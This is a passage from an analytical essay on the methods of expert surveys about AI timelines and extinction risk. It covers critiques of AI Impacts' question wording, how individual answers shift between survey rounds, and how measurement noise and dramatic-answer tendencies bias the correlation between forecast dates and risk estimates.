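Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, thinks AI Impacts' questions influence respondents even when they contain no number. He told Scientific American that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His main example was that some tell people to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer could then support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents did a careful risk analysis, and wanted funders to pay for detailed studies of each risk.

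Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions gave no mechanism for extinction and were unclear about what the AI would be able to do and when.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. She did not want this to exclude other topics, but thought at least one survey should cover it.

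Dietterich is right that a 5% answer to a question that assumes HLMI will arrive is not a 5% forecast of disaster. The assumption is still useful for comparing dates with risk, because it keeps doubts about whether HLMI will arrive out of the risk estimate. It also does not seem to have raised the answers, since the averages were higher on the direct questions, which do not assume HLMI.

His broader worry is harder to dismiss. Every version of the risk question mentions extinction, so comparing the versions can't show what effect the word has. AI Impacts could test the word's effect by asking some respondents about the long-run effects of AI without naming an example of a bad outcome. Van Erven's complaint matters because, if a question leaves the scenario open, the same person may picture a different one each time and give a different answer.

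### Answers that change over time

Researchers have rarely asked the same people about AGI dates twice. Zhang and colleagues did so in 2019, when they contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two years. The group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

With only 49 people, this change was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the change for the wider field, whose combined date moved only from 2058 to 2060. A combined date can stay stable even when many individual answers change, since some people may move earlier while others move later. A large shift does not prove that individual answers are unreliable either. If all 49 people had moved their dates back by 14 years, they would have kept the same order, and a median split would have put each of them in the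 same half both times.

Estimates of risk also moved. In 2019, the median estimate of the chance that machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts rounds before and after it. Timelines in the wider field had barely changed since 2016, so they do not explain the drop.

Some answers are inconsistent even within a single sitting. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 196 people (7% of respondents) gave a milestone a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which cannot be right. AI Impacts removed those answers. One tournament participant recalled people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

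This kind of error makes the link between dates and risk look weaker than it is. Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable view and random noise. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that comes from the stable views. If the noise is random, asking the same people again soon afterwards would give a correlation equal to the reliability. Noise leaves the covariance of the two answers (how much they vary together) unchanged but spreads each of them out, so their standard deviations grow by a factor of 1/√reliability. Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviations gives

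observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of dates × reliability of risk)

Unreliable answers weaken an observed correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose both reliabilities are 0.6. The square root of their product is then also 0.6, so the summit survey's observed correlation of −0.25 implies a true correlation of −0.25 ÷ 0.6, or about −0.42. With this corrected figure, the arcsine formula gives a combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists of 36%, down from 42%.

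| Reliability of each answer | Implied correlation between views | Share of people off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.25 | 42% |
| 0.8 | −0.31 | 40% |
| 0.6 | −0.42 | 36% |
| 0.4 | −0.63 | 29% |

If the 59 summit respondents' answers had a reliability of 0.6, about 21 people would be off the diagonal in their underlying views, compared with about 25 in their answers. These totals are calculated, and they are close enough to suggest that noise has little effect on the count, though it affects individual labels more. About 22% of people would give a date on the opposite side of the median from their stable view, and about 22% would do the same for risk, so about a third of respondents would be wrongly placed on or off the diagonal. Most of these errors cancel out in the total, but many of the people labelled "long-timeline pessimists" in such a survey would not hold that view.

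The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, because none of these surveys has a published reliability for both questions. Correcting for noise by dividing by 0.6 also widens the summit's 95% interval, from (−0.48, 0.01) to (−0.80, 0.02). The correction makes a strong link more plausible but doesn't rule out that there is no link.

Reliability could be estimated better. About 2,600 people in the 2023 survey answered two risk questions, and the correlation between their answers would give a rough reliability for risk, though probably a slightly low one because the questions differ in what they cover. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide a reliability for dates by repeating its AGI question, ideally after a short gap. People who change their date after three years of AI progress may have learned something, and the formula would wrongly treat that change as noise.

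### Errors that could create a link

Most of the problems described here make any link between dates and risk look weaker than it is. Rounding, careless answers and pooling different versions of the date question all add error to one answer without shifting the other in the same direction. This error pushes the correlation towards zero and the median-split share towards 50%.

Errors that affect both answers can do the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Some people may choose dramatic numbers whatever the topic, which would be an artefact. Karger suggested another explanation, that people have general beliefs about how fragile the world is, which would be a real opinion. The correlation between topics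 does not distinguish these explanations.

A fairly modest taste for dramatic answers would be enough to produce the correlation seen at the summit, even if people's true views about dates and risk were unrelated. If it led some people to give earlier dates and higher risks, and accounted for a quarter of the variation in each answer, the correlation would be −0.25, the same as at the summit. The attenuation formula would then be misleading, because it assumes that the errors in the two answers are independent. Dividing by 0.6 would give a correlation of −0.42 when the true one is zero.

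Anchoring can have a similar effect when communities are exposed to different numbers. Suppose members of one community often hear "2032" and "25%", and members of another often hear "2060" and "1%". If everyone repeats roughly what they have heard, pooling their answers produces a strong correlation between early dates and high risk, even if nobody has thought about how one affects the other.

Analysts could use AI Impacts' 2023 data to test whether a tendency to write large numbers affects the expected link between early HLMI and high risk. Among people who gave years, this tendency would produce late dates and high risks, the opposite of the expected link. Among people who gave probabilities, it would produce high chances of early HLMI and high risks, which matches the expected link. A real link between views should appear in both halves. Each half has at least 800 or so people who also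 answered the impact question, so the margin of error on each correlation would be about 0.07. The test would not detect a taste for dramatic answers, because that would lead to early dates and high risks in both halves. Detecting that would require each person's answers to questions unrelated to AI, such as the tournament's questions on nuclear weapons and pandemics.
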